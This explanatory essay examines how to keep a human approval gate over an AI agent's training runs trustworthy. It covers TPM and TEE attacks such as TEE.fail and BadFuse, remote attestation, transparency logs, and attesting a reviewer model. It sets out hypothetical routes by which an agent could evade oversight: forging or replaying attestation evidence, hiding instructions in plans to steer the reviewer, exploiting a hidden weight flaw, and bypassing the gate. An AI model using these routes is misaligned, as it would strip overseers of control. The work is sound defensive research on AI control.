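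In November 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin reported that an attacker can return some firmware TPMs to an earlier state. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) explains that these TPMs keep their saved state, including the count of wrong PIN guesses, on a separate memory chip. Someone who opens the case can replace that state with an older copy, which restores the old count. *Hello Again* (2026) calculates that this cuts the worst-case time to guess a six-digit BitLocker PIN from 19 years to 20 days. AMD plans to release most of its fixes by February 2027. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* that fixing a related flaw in Winbond memory chips requires new hardware.

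### Adding a person to the start-up

Werling and colleagues recommend TPMs inside the processor for new designs, because a separate chip has exposed connections. That is reasonable against a thief who has ten minutes with a laptop, but the faulTPM and *Hello Again* attacks show that it does not protect the key from someone with more time. For the gate, a locked cage and a second secret probably matter more than the type of TPM.

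The second secret could be a passphrase that a person types at the gate's machine whenever it starts. How much protection it adds depends on how the software uses it. BitLocker makes the PIN part of the encryption, so an attacker who has extracted the TPM's secrets still has to guess the PIN. Jacob and colleagues found that a Linux tool, systemd-cryptenroll, only had the TPM check the PIN, so an attacker who broke the TPM got the disk key immediately. They proposed a fix to the tool's maintainers.

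The passphrase also has to be much stronger than usual. Jacob and colleagues estimated that guessing a typical 20-character password would take 2.1 years at about 1,000 tries per second on one graphics processor. An agent with 2,000 such processors could do it in under ten hours, but a password of 20 randomly chosen characters would still take it far too long to guess.

A passphrase also makes frequent restarts inconvenient. The company might want to restart the gate every night to clear changes in memory and take fresh measurements, but somebody would have to come in each time to type the passphrase. If the company stores the passphrase on the cluster to avoid this, the agent can start the gate without a person.

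## Remote attestation and forged evidence

The gate's machine can keep an accurate record of the code it loaded, but the approver in another city needs to see that record and have a reason to believe it. The agent may run the network between them, so the approver can't trust an unsigned message saying that the right gate is running. With remote attestation, the machine sends a signed report of what code it has loaded. This addresses the third condition, that people can check the trusted component from a distance.

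### One exchange, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for these reports. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes three main roles. The attester is the machine that provides evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. In the cluster, the gate's machine is the attester and the approver is the relying party. The verifier is a program that, in this example, runs on the approver's laptop.

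Suppose the approver wants to check the gate before approving a plan.

1. The laptop picks a long random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the gate's machine as a challenge.
2. The machine collects the hashes that it recorded at start-up.
3. A protected part of the machine signs the hashes and the nonce together, using a private key that is supposed never to leave it.
4. The machine returns the signed evidence with a chain of certificates. The chain leads from the machine's key to the chip manufacturer's root key, which the laptop already holds, and so identifies the signer as a genuine chip.
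5. The laptop checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the hashes with the reference values that the company recorded when it built version 2 of the gate.
6. If everything matches, the approver signs the plan and sends it. If not, the approver sends nothing and somebody goes to look at the machine.

Without the nonce, the agent could save a good report from March, replace the gate, and send the same report again in June. Nobody could have predicted the nonce, so the signature must be newer than the challenge, but the hashes may still be old. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may sign values long after it recorded them, and that its state may change immediately after it signs. A report signed in June can therefore accurately describe a start-up in March.

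It also matters who runs the verifier. A machine can send its evidence to a central verifier and show the result to many relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. This is convenient for a large organisation, but the approver then depends on the central service, and if that service runs on the cluster, the agent may control it. The approver's laptop is a better place for the verifier, as long as the agent doesn't manage the laptop too.

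Most organisations find the comparison with reference values difficult. Unmitigated Risk, the blog of security specialist Ryan Hurst, cites a survey in which 84% of IT leaders named checking attestations as their top challenge in adopting this technology. A machine can report what it loaded, but nobody has built a reliable way to distribute the correct values for every version of every manufacturer's firmware. The company has the gate's hash because it built the gate, but it needs the manufacturer's help to get the correct values for the firmware underneath.

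### A secret in somebody else's hands

Either a TPM or a trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign the evidence. A TEE is a region of a processor whose contents are shielded from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can also run the program that the evidence describes. If the gate ran in a TEE, an agent with full control of the operating system should still be unable to read the gate's keys or change its memory.

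*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the roles of the cloud company that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it, and the customer who controls the data. Intel's SGX shields part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield whole virtual machines. Nvidia offers similar protection for its AI processors. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists training proprietary AI models among the uses of TEEs, along with confidential cryptocurrency transactions and encrypted chats.

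A website's owner holds the site's private key and wants to protect it, but an attestation key is stored in a machine whose owner may be the person the evidence is meant to check. The chip must protect the key from someone who can open the case, for as long as anyone relies on its reports.

An attacker can also use a key extracted from one machine to forge evidence about another. Suppose the approver's laptop accepts evidence from any genuine chip of a certain model. The attacker can then buy a machine with that chip, extract its key at home and sign false reports about the gate. Guarding the company's own machine doesn't prevent this, because the check is only as secure as the least protected chip of that model anywhere.

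### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had argued that such attacks needed a specialised laboratory. The researchers needed physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

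The weakness was in how the processors encrypt memory. On current Intel and AMD servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the traffic between processor and memory can't read it directly, but can see when values repeat, and the repetitions can reveal a secret. Intel's older version for personal computers did not have this weakness, but Intel changed the design for servers to raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The encryption is built into the hardware, and Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change it.

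The researchers attacked machines with the status "UpToDate", Intel's term for a platform with all current security updates, so a stricter update policy would not have rejected the forged evidence. With a stolen key, they could sign reports for software running on any computer, even one without a TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

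The attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation, although the researchers did not break Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's AI processors sign their own reports, but SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that Nvidia's scheme depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. After forging the main processor's evidence, they could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They ran AI workloads without protection while passing both checks. In an AI cluster, evidence about many AI processors may therefore depend on a key in an ordinary Intel or AMD chip beside them.

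Two attacks from a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used cheap devices attached to the memory, but worked only with the older DDR4. TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, which current servers use. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain test network, which then sent them the secret from which it derives its keys.

That result suggests it would be safer for a person to install the gate's signing key at its machine than for the company to send the key to any machine that passes attestation. Many systems send secrets that way. Hurst describes an Nvidia reference design in which a key service releases the decryption key for an AI model once a machine passes the check. If the company delivered the gate's signing key like this, anyone with a forged report could get the key and order the processors to start. A forged report doesn't start a run by itself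 if the approver only uses attestation to decide whether to send a plan, but it does hide the fact that a lookalike or an old version has replaced the gate.

### BadFuse and proof of an update

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, but BadFuse, an attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors (code-named Milan), needs only software. Shen and Qin described BadFuse in May 2026 in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* and used it to obtain the root secret behind the processor's attestation keys.

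AMD had designed those keys to solve an older problem. In its first TEEs, each chip had one attestation key that never changed. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to take the key, and then sign reports that listed the newest firmware version. The stolen key would still work even after the owner updated the firmware.

With SEV-SNP, AMD gave each firmware version its own key. The chip's fuses hold a root secret *S*, and the chip calculates a separate secret for each version *v* from 0 to 255. Leaving out some details, the rule is

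*s*(*v*) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*S*)

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function H. For version 4 it hashes *S* 251 times, and for version 3 it hashes once more, so *s*(3) = H(*s*(4)). Firmware version 3 receives only *s*(3). From this it can calculate the secrets of versions 2, 1 and 0, but it would have to run the hash function backwards to get *s*(4), which nobody can feasibly do.

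An attacker who breaks version 3 can therefore sign reports only as version 3 or older. If the approver's laptop requires version 4, it will reject those reports. A report signed with version 4's key is supposed to prove that the chip has an up-to-date version, even if every older version is vulnerable.

Anyone who has *S* can calculate the secret for every version, so this proof then fails. Shen and Qin could forge reports for any version, including ones AMD had not yet released. They needed full control of the machine's software and the ability to replace its firmware. On many servers, an administrator can replace the firmware remotely. The chip still accepted an old AMD-signed version with a known flaw, and AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the secret, but not writes to them.

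The agent in the cluster is much closer to meeting these conditions than the conditions for TEE.fail, because it installs firmware and operates the management controllers. On a Milan machine, it might run flawed firmware and still send the approver a valid report describing a fully updated system. The approver could not fix this by requiring a newer version, because the agent could sign as that version too.

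AMD and the researchers disagree about how much this matters. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. Shen and Qin agree that newer firmware prevents it, but the chip's permanent boot code can't refuse the older firmware, so an attacker can reinstall it. When they reported BadFuse, AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because an attacker must use the earlier flaw first. This is a weak answer, because the purpose of a separate key for each version was to keep reports trustworthy after an attacker had broken an old version.

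Shen and Qin showed the full attack only on Milan. In later generations, AMD added a firmware check that blocks the first stage. A company that buys new hardware for its gate can avoid this flaw, but the approver would have to reject all Milan chips, no matter how recent their reported firmware is.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside its threat model, the set of attackers that a design is meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD has sometimes done more than its threat model requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware mitigations for another reported attack on AMD's security processor, although the company also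 considers that attack physical and out of scope.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), published four months before TEE.fail, had already pointed out that Intel and AMD exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, so users have to trust the place where the machine is kept. Some of the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues studied let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere. The operators of these networks had chosen TEEs so that they would not have to trust one another, but they were relying on a protection that the manufacturers had never promised.

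The vendors' protection assumes a guarded building, but a standard attestation report contains no evidence of where the machine is. The approver therefore can't check the condition on which the rest of the evidence depends. The vendors' reply also doesn't cover BadFuse, because that attack needs no physical access.

In *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, Hurst starts from a rule, published by Scott Culp of Microsoft in 2000, that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. Hurst argues that attestation works best when the user has the device, the device is separate and tamper-resistant, and the claim is narrow. For example, a YubiKey, a small security key that plugs into a computer, can prove that it generated a certain private key and will not export it. This works because nobody has both the device and a reason to break into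 it.

He still thinks TEEs are useful in the cloud because they can give a customer evidence that a signing service ran a particular program, which helps against a rogue administrator or an altered software build. But he thinks they can't prove that a determined cloud company hasn't looked inside.

Hurst is right that possession matters, but ownership alone protects the gate from only some attackers. The TPMs that leaked keys through timing were often in computers their users owned. BadFuse would also work on a Milan server in the company's basement if the agent could replace the server's firmware. The company needs to run the gate on a machine that it physically holds and that the agent cannot update.

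### If a cloud company owns the cluster

If the company rents all its machines, including the gate's, then by Hurst's rule attestation can't rule out interference by the cloud company. But the approver is mainly worried about the agent, which would need a person to attach equipment inside the data centre before it could use TEE.fail on the gate. The essay by the Ritual employee describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. Most AI companies would struggle to match that in their own server rooms.

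Renting may also help against BadFuse. A customer who rents virtual machines normally can't replace the firmware of the server beneath them, so an agent with only the customer's access can't either. If the AI company rents whole servers, whether the agent can replace the firmware depends on what the cloud company allows. So if the agent is the only attacker, a large cloud company's data centre could well be safer than the AI company's own building.

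The approver has little protection against the cloud company itself. The cloud company's staff control the hardware, the firmware and the network, and according to the essay, a government can secretly compel a provider to cooperate. The cloud company also owns the processors that train the models, and could start them without the gate even if the gate is genuine and its evidence is sound. Two groups of people would have the final say, so it would be misleading to describe the gate as under the AI company's control.

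The two threats differ less if the cloud company also hands its operations to AI agents. Guards at the door check a technician's identity, but they may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent wrote the work order.

The company could keep the gate on a small machine in its own locked room and rent only the processors. This would cost little and put the gate on the favourable side of Hurst's argument, since the approver could inspect the gate in person and the attestation would mainly have to withstand software attacks. The company would still depend on the cloud provider to ensure that the processors carry out the gate's commands.

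### Tying evidence to a place or an owner

A nonce does not stop an impostor from forwarding the challenge to a genuine machine and returning its answer. In the cluster, the agent could leave a genuine gate running to answer challenges while another program sends orders to the processors. The evidence should therefore include the public key that the processors use to check orders. Researchers have also proposed ways to show where the genuine machine is or who owns it.

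In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine evidence from a TEE with evidence from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud company. Both include measurements of the same start-up, and the verifier checks that these measurements agree. This ties the TEE's report to a machine in the cloud company's data centre. The researchers proved in a formal model that their design resists relayed evidence even if the host's software is malicious, and they built a version for Intel TDX on Google's cloud.

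The design's central assumption is that the cloud company is a neutral third party, because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own machines than it could gain. This is plausible for an ordinary customer's data, but less certain for a training run that might be worth billions, or if a government orders the attack. The design also works only where the cloud company vouches for its TPMs, so the AI company could not use it unchanged in its own server room.

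*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler check that any organisation can set up. Every chip with a TEE from Intel, AMD or Arm has a unique identifier, which the verifier can read from the evidence or the manufacturer's certificates. When the organisation installs a machine, it signs a certificate for that identifier. The verifier later makes all the usual checks and also confirms that the organisation has certified the chip's identifier. Evidence forged with a key stolen from a machine outside the organisation fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a chip the organisation has not certified.

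In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. He tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate from a lost or compromised machine without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips, in which a machine's owner signs a statement of ownership for that machine (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, 2026).

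Sakurai considers Proof of Cloud slower, because a TPM takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its part of the evidence, and more exposed, because a TPM has flaws of its own. Neither objection is very strong for the gate. Half a second is unimportant when a person has to read the plan, and a second independent root of trust is useful as long as the verifier requires both.

TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines. It also doesn't protect against software attacks that steal a key from an approved machine. If the agent used BadFuse on the gate's own server, the forged reports would carry the approved identifier and pass. Endorsing the owner keeps other people's machines out, but it can't show that the key in the owner's machine is still secret.

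With only two or three gates, the company may not need either system. Birkholz and colleagues describe a verifier that stores the keys of individual devices instead of trusting everything a manufacturer vouches for. The company could record each gate's key when it installs the machine and reject all others. It would have to update the list whenever a firmware update changed a key, but a gate should rarely need such firmware updates. Sakurai avoids this problem by using the chip's identifier instead. With a list of keys, the approver would depend only on a few chips in a locked room, and a key stolen from any other chip would be useless.

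### A report for every run

So far, the approver has checked the gate before sending a plan but hasn't learned what the gate did afterward. Hurst recommends a new attestation for every operation. In GoodKey CA, a service he is building to issue digital certificates, each certificate gets its own attestation containing a hash that covers the certificate, so the evidence applies to one particular action by the service.

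The gate could do the same whenever it releases processors. Its report would include the hash of the plan, the approver's signature and the order it sent. Suppose the agent restarted version 1, which lets one approval start any number of runs. If version 1 also produced these reports, a hundred runs from one approval would leave a hundred reports with the same plan hash. No single report would look wrong, but the approver could discover the reuse the same day by comparing them.

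Hurst writes that this kind of attestation shows the machine appeared to be in the correct state when it performed the critical action. That is true only if the measurements are current, and hashes taken at start-up may be out of date. An attacker who has the attestation key can also produce a convincing report for every forged order.

Hurst also recommends sending such reports to a transparency log, a public list where people can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. Several independent witnesses sign the log, so its operator can't show different versions to different people. The company could keep its plans secret by publishing only hashes. If the gate numbered its reports, a report the agent held back would leave a gap in the sequence.

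The log would also help expose a stolen key, because an approver might notice a report for a plan they never signed. But a thief could avoid the log, and a run that bypassed the gate would produce no report. To find such runs, someone would have to compare the log with an independent record of what the processors did.

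## What attestation can say about an AI model

Attestation works well for the gate because people have examined its code and perhaps proved it correct. If the approver knows that this exact program is running, they also have a good idea of how it will behave. Knowing exactly which AI model is running doesn't give the approver as good an idea of its behavior, but the company may still want attestation for the model.

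Suppose nobody can carefully read forty plans a day, so the company adds a second AI model, the reviewer, which reads each plan and lists anything the approver should look at. The agent maintains the machines the reviewer runs on. Before relying on a review that found no problems, the approver wants to know that it came from the model the company tested.

### Identity and behaviour

A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to an input. They are stored in files, which anyone can hash and sign. Nvidia signs models in its catalogue so that customers can confirm who published a model and that nobody has altered it. With remote attestation, the approver could also confirm that a distant machine had loaded the signed weights.

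Attestation establishes which model is running. The approver needs other evidence to judge how that model will behave. For the gate, that evidence is a code inspection and a proof. For the reviewer, it is mostly test results, because nobody has a complete specification of a good review or can work out from the weights how the model will respond to every possible plan.

The weights might have a hidden flaw. Suppose the reviewer overlooks any danger in plans with a certain unusual feature, which one plan in 100,000 has by chance. If the company tests the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary plans, there is about a 90% chance that none of them has the feature. If the tests miss the flaw and the company approves the weights, every later attestation will accurately report that the approved weights are running. At forty plans a day, a plan with the feature would turn up by chance about once in seven years,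 but an agent that knew about the feature could add it to any plan it wanted to get past the reviewer.

A reviewer with sound weights can also receive hostile instructions. The company writes the reviewer's system instructions, which tell it what to look for. If the agent changed them on the server, their hash would change, and the approver could notice. But the agent also writes the plans, and it could hide an instruction to the reviewer inside one. The reviewer might follow that instruction even though its weights and system instructions both match their approved hashes.

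*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses the same problem in research funding, where applicants write the documents that a model scores. The proposed system removes invisible text, flags suspicious passages and keeps hashes of the original and cleaned documents. A signed record links these hashes to the model, the scoring rules and the result, so an auditor can check what the model read. This would help the company investigate a bad approval. Bicakci still considers hidden instructions an open problem and claims only that attestation makes part of the process checkable, not that the evaluation is fair or correct.

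New tools can change what a model does even if its weights and instructions stay the same. Suppose an engineer connects the reviewer to a database of past runs and lets it move doubtful plans to the back of the queue. The agent maintains the database, so it influences what the reviewer knows. The reviewer's mistakes, which used to produce only bad comments, can now also delay runs. A hash of the tool list would reveal the new connections, but not what the database will return later. To limit the damage, the company would have to check the reviewer's actions as well as its identity.

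### Measuring the whole service

An attestation of the reviewer therefore has to cover much more than the weights.

| Part | What an unapproved change could do | What a matching measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including any small add-on sets | Replace the reviewer with another model | How the model responds to new plans |
| Serving code | Leave out part of a plan or alter the answer | Flaws in the approved code |
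| System instructions | Tell the reviewer to ignore a danger | Instructions hidden in the plan |
| Tools | Give the reviewer new powers or new sources of information | What the tools return |
| Path from processor to accelerator | Move the work to an unprotected chip | Physical attacks and forged evidence |

Large models run on accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, but the trusted execution environment (TEE) that signs the final report is usually in the main processor. The approver therefore needs evidence that the accelerator is genuine, that its protections are on, and that the reviewer's data went only to that accelerator.

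*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) links the accelerator to the main processor's attestation in two steps. The accelerator signs a report on its own firmware and settings, which the main processor includes in its evidence. The two chips also agree on a secret session key, which ties their later communication to the accelerator that made the report. An attacker with a stolen attestation key, as in TEE.fail, can still forge the link.

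### Attesting where a model came from

The PAL\*M framework, released in January 2026, attests operations as well as files. For a training run, the evidence contains hashes of the dataset, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights. This evidence shows that the training process produced these weights from this data. PAL\*M can produce similar evidence for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), testing a model and answering a prompt.

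PAL\*M helps when a model changes for a legitimate reason. For example, the company might quantize the reviewer's weights, which means rounding them to save memory. The quantized model has a different hash, even if it gives nearly the same answers. With PAL\*M, the company can prove that it made the new weights by quantizing the approved ones. The company would still have to test the new model, because the rounding may have changed some answers.

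Training data was harder to attest. A large dataset may not fit in the TEE's protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk where an attacker could alter it during the run. The training program also reads the records in random order. If it combined their hashes with the extend rule used in measured boot, every order would give a different result. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead:

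dataset measurement = *h*(*b*₁) × *h*(*b*₂) × … × *h*(*b*ₙ) mod *q*

Here *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the records and *q* is a very large prime number. If three records had the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and *q* were 11, their product would be 105 and the result would be 6, regardless of the records' order. Each *b* also includes the record's position in the dataset. If the program tries to read record 4 and the disk returns record 9, the result changes.

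The researchers tested PAL\*M on a server with Intel TDX and one H100. Their baseline was the same protected server without PAL\*M's measurements, so the figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself. The table gives some of their results. Any dataset used was kept on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
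| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| A session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| A single prompt with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Calculating statistics about a dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |

The paper's figure for common operations is under 11%, but that is the extra time as a share of the longer, measured run. For a single prompt, about 27 of the 29 extra seconds went into measurement, mainly hashing 15 GB of weights. A session needs this measurement only once, so the reviewer could load its weights in the morning and assess plans all day with modest extra delay.

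The researchers also checked PAL\*M's protocol with a formal verification tool. Their proof assumes the TEEs work as specified, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels such as timing leaks. They leave training across many machines to future work, which is a serious gap for the cluster, where a single run might use thousands of processors.

An attested test result is the closest PAL\*M comes to evidence about behaviour. The company could prove to an outsider that the reviewer got a certain score on a certain set of plans, without revealing the weights. The proof rules out an invented score or a test of some other model. But the reviewer with the hidden flaw would also have scored well, and the proof of its score would be valid.

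### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks whatever breaks its rules. Users of an online AI agent usually can't tell whether the developer runs the guardrail it advertises. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes using a TEE to prove that the developer runs it.

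The developer loads a public guardrail and a small wrapper program into the TEE, which measures both. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and is not measured, but the wrapper passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. Each answer can carry a signed report containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user who has the public code can check that this version of the guardrail handled the exchange.

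The researchers built the system on AWS's Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and made it available through the messaging service Telegram. The TEE made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower, and each report added a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for the smallest ordinary machine that could run the agent. In simulated attacks, the check detected every change to the guardrail's code, the report or the answer.

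Jin and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as evidence of safety. In their tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways to get harmful answers past it. Because the TEE does not measure the agent, a flaw in the surrounding program might let the agent skip the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions and contain no executable code.

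The prototype also ran both the agent's main model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 on outside services, so the attestation report proves that the measured code was set up to send each message to Llama Guard 3, but doesn't measure Llama Guard 3's weights. The researchers leave users to decide whether to trust those services. A company that wanted proof of which weights its reviewer used would do better to run the model inside the protected system, as PAL\*M does.

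Even with these limits, the approver could use such a proof to confirm that the reviewer received the full text of every plan. Without it, the agent might skip the reviewer for a few plans and write the reassuring comments itself.

### A public record of approved software

All these checks compare a measurement with a list of approved values, so someone has to protect that list from tampering. If the agent could add a value to the list on one approver's laptop, it could give that approver a modified version of the reviewer. A transparency log, which Hurst recommends for the gate's reports, would make this harder because everyone would see the same list.

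These logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry changes that final hash. To confirm that an entry is in a log of a million entries, a device needs only about 20 other hashes, so even a phone can do it quickly.

Apple uses a transparency log for Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple said it would record the measurement of every production release in the log and publish the software within 90 days. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. Apple therefore could not secretly send one person's requests to a server with special software unless it also bypassed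 the check on that person's device.

Later that year Apple released tools that let researchers check the log's consistency and run the published software on a Mac. It also published the source code of some security components and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. Outsiders can therefore examine far more than most cloud companies allow. Users benefit automatically from the check on their device, although few could examine the software themselves.

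Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the servers' chips, vouches for their keys and writes the software on the user's device that performs the check. Researchers have to analyse much of the server software without its source code. A bad release could handle requests for weeks before Apple had to publish it, although the evidence would remain in the log. The research tools use demonstration models, so researchers can learn little from them about how Apple's production models behave.

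The company could keep a similar log of the reviewer's weights, system instructions and tools, and have every approver's laptop reject any version not in the log. One approver might then notice a change that another missed. If the agent could read the reviewer's instructions, it could use them to write more persuasive plans. The company could keep them secret by again publishing only hashes and letting an outside auditor read the text.

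### Changes after the measurement

Like the gate's code, a model's weights can change in memory after the machine has measured them. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (October 29, 2026), Eclypsium announced that it and Nvidia had demonstrated this risk. They found that compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two of the results. In one, altered weights raised a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack could take less than a minute. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's description of an "integrity gap" between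 the files that a machine verified and the state that produces its answers.

A small change could be hard to spot in ordinary use. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports Eclypsium's warning that a code-writing model could be biased towards one insecure pattern. The reviewer might likewise work normally on almost every plan but overlook one kind of danger. The effect would resemble the hidden flaw described earlier, but the company's tests could not have found it because it was not in the weights when the company ran them.

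Nvidia's response was more reassuring than Eclypsium's announcement. According to 何, a spokesperson said the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block them. Both companies may be right, because these protections help only on machines where they are switched on. Nvidia has also acknowledged that server management controllers often run outside normal security monitoring, and that a compromise of one can be hard or impossible to detect.

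Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. It is also not fully independent of its partner, Nvidia, whose start-up program it joined ten months before the demonstration (Eclypsium, 2025). However, 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings. The result is also plausible because software with enough control over an unprotected machine can change anything in its memory.

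The approver's laptop should therefore reject evidence from any accelerator whose memory protections are off. The H100 includes this status in its report. The reviewer, like the gate, should run on machines whose firmware the agent can't update. With these safeguards in place, the gate should still require a human signature, even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong with a plan.

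## Routing every consequential action through the trusted component

The trusted component can be correct, unaltered and genuine and still protect nothing if the agent can start a training run without it. The fourth condition, that nothing can bypass the trusted component, therefore requires complete mediation. This means the agent can only propose a consequential action, and the action runs only after the trusted component approves it.

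Aircraft engineers have long used a related arrangement, and their experience shows what a simple component needs in order to overrule a much more capable one.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001, Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, but a decision module switches control to a simple, verified controller when the machine nears a safety limit. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

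*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but somebody has proved a slow one correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

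In flight, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the aircraft unstable and allow the rest. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

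This works because the system can measure how close the aircraft is to the limit. The limit has to leave room for recovery, since a crash can become unavoidable before the machine breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 30 metres per second, braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 75 metres. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels another 3 metres between checks, so the brakes have to take over while the wall is still at least 78 metres away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this kind of margin, based on how fast the machine's state can change and the time between checks.

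The simple controller also needs a safe state it can reach, such as a stopped car or a level climb, and the safety parts have to run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) extended the design to handle a complex controller infected with malware, with the safety controller and decision module on separate hardware. This is another reason to run the gate on its own machine.

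Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism doesn't become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to reverify it when they change that controller. A gate with this property would do much to meet the sixth condition, that the component keeps its authority as the system grows more capable. But the property depends on drawing the boundary correctly, which remains difficult even for physical machines. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the simple controller can recover.

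Training runs suit this approach better than most of an agent's actions, because idle processors are a safe state that the gate can easily maintain. For other actions, such as switching off a faulty cooling pump, refusing may be as dangerous as agreeing. There is also no instrument that measures how close a training plan is to causing harm, so the gate relies on a list of actions that need approval, which is much weaker than a measured boundary.

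### One request through the cluster

Suppose the agent wants to train a model on 2,000 processors for six days.

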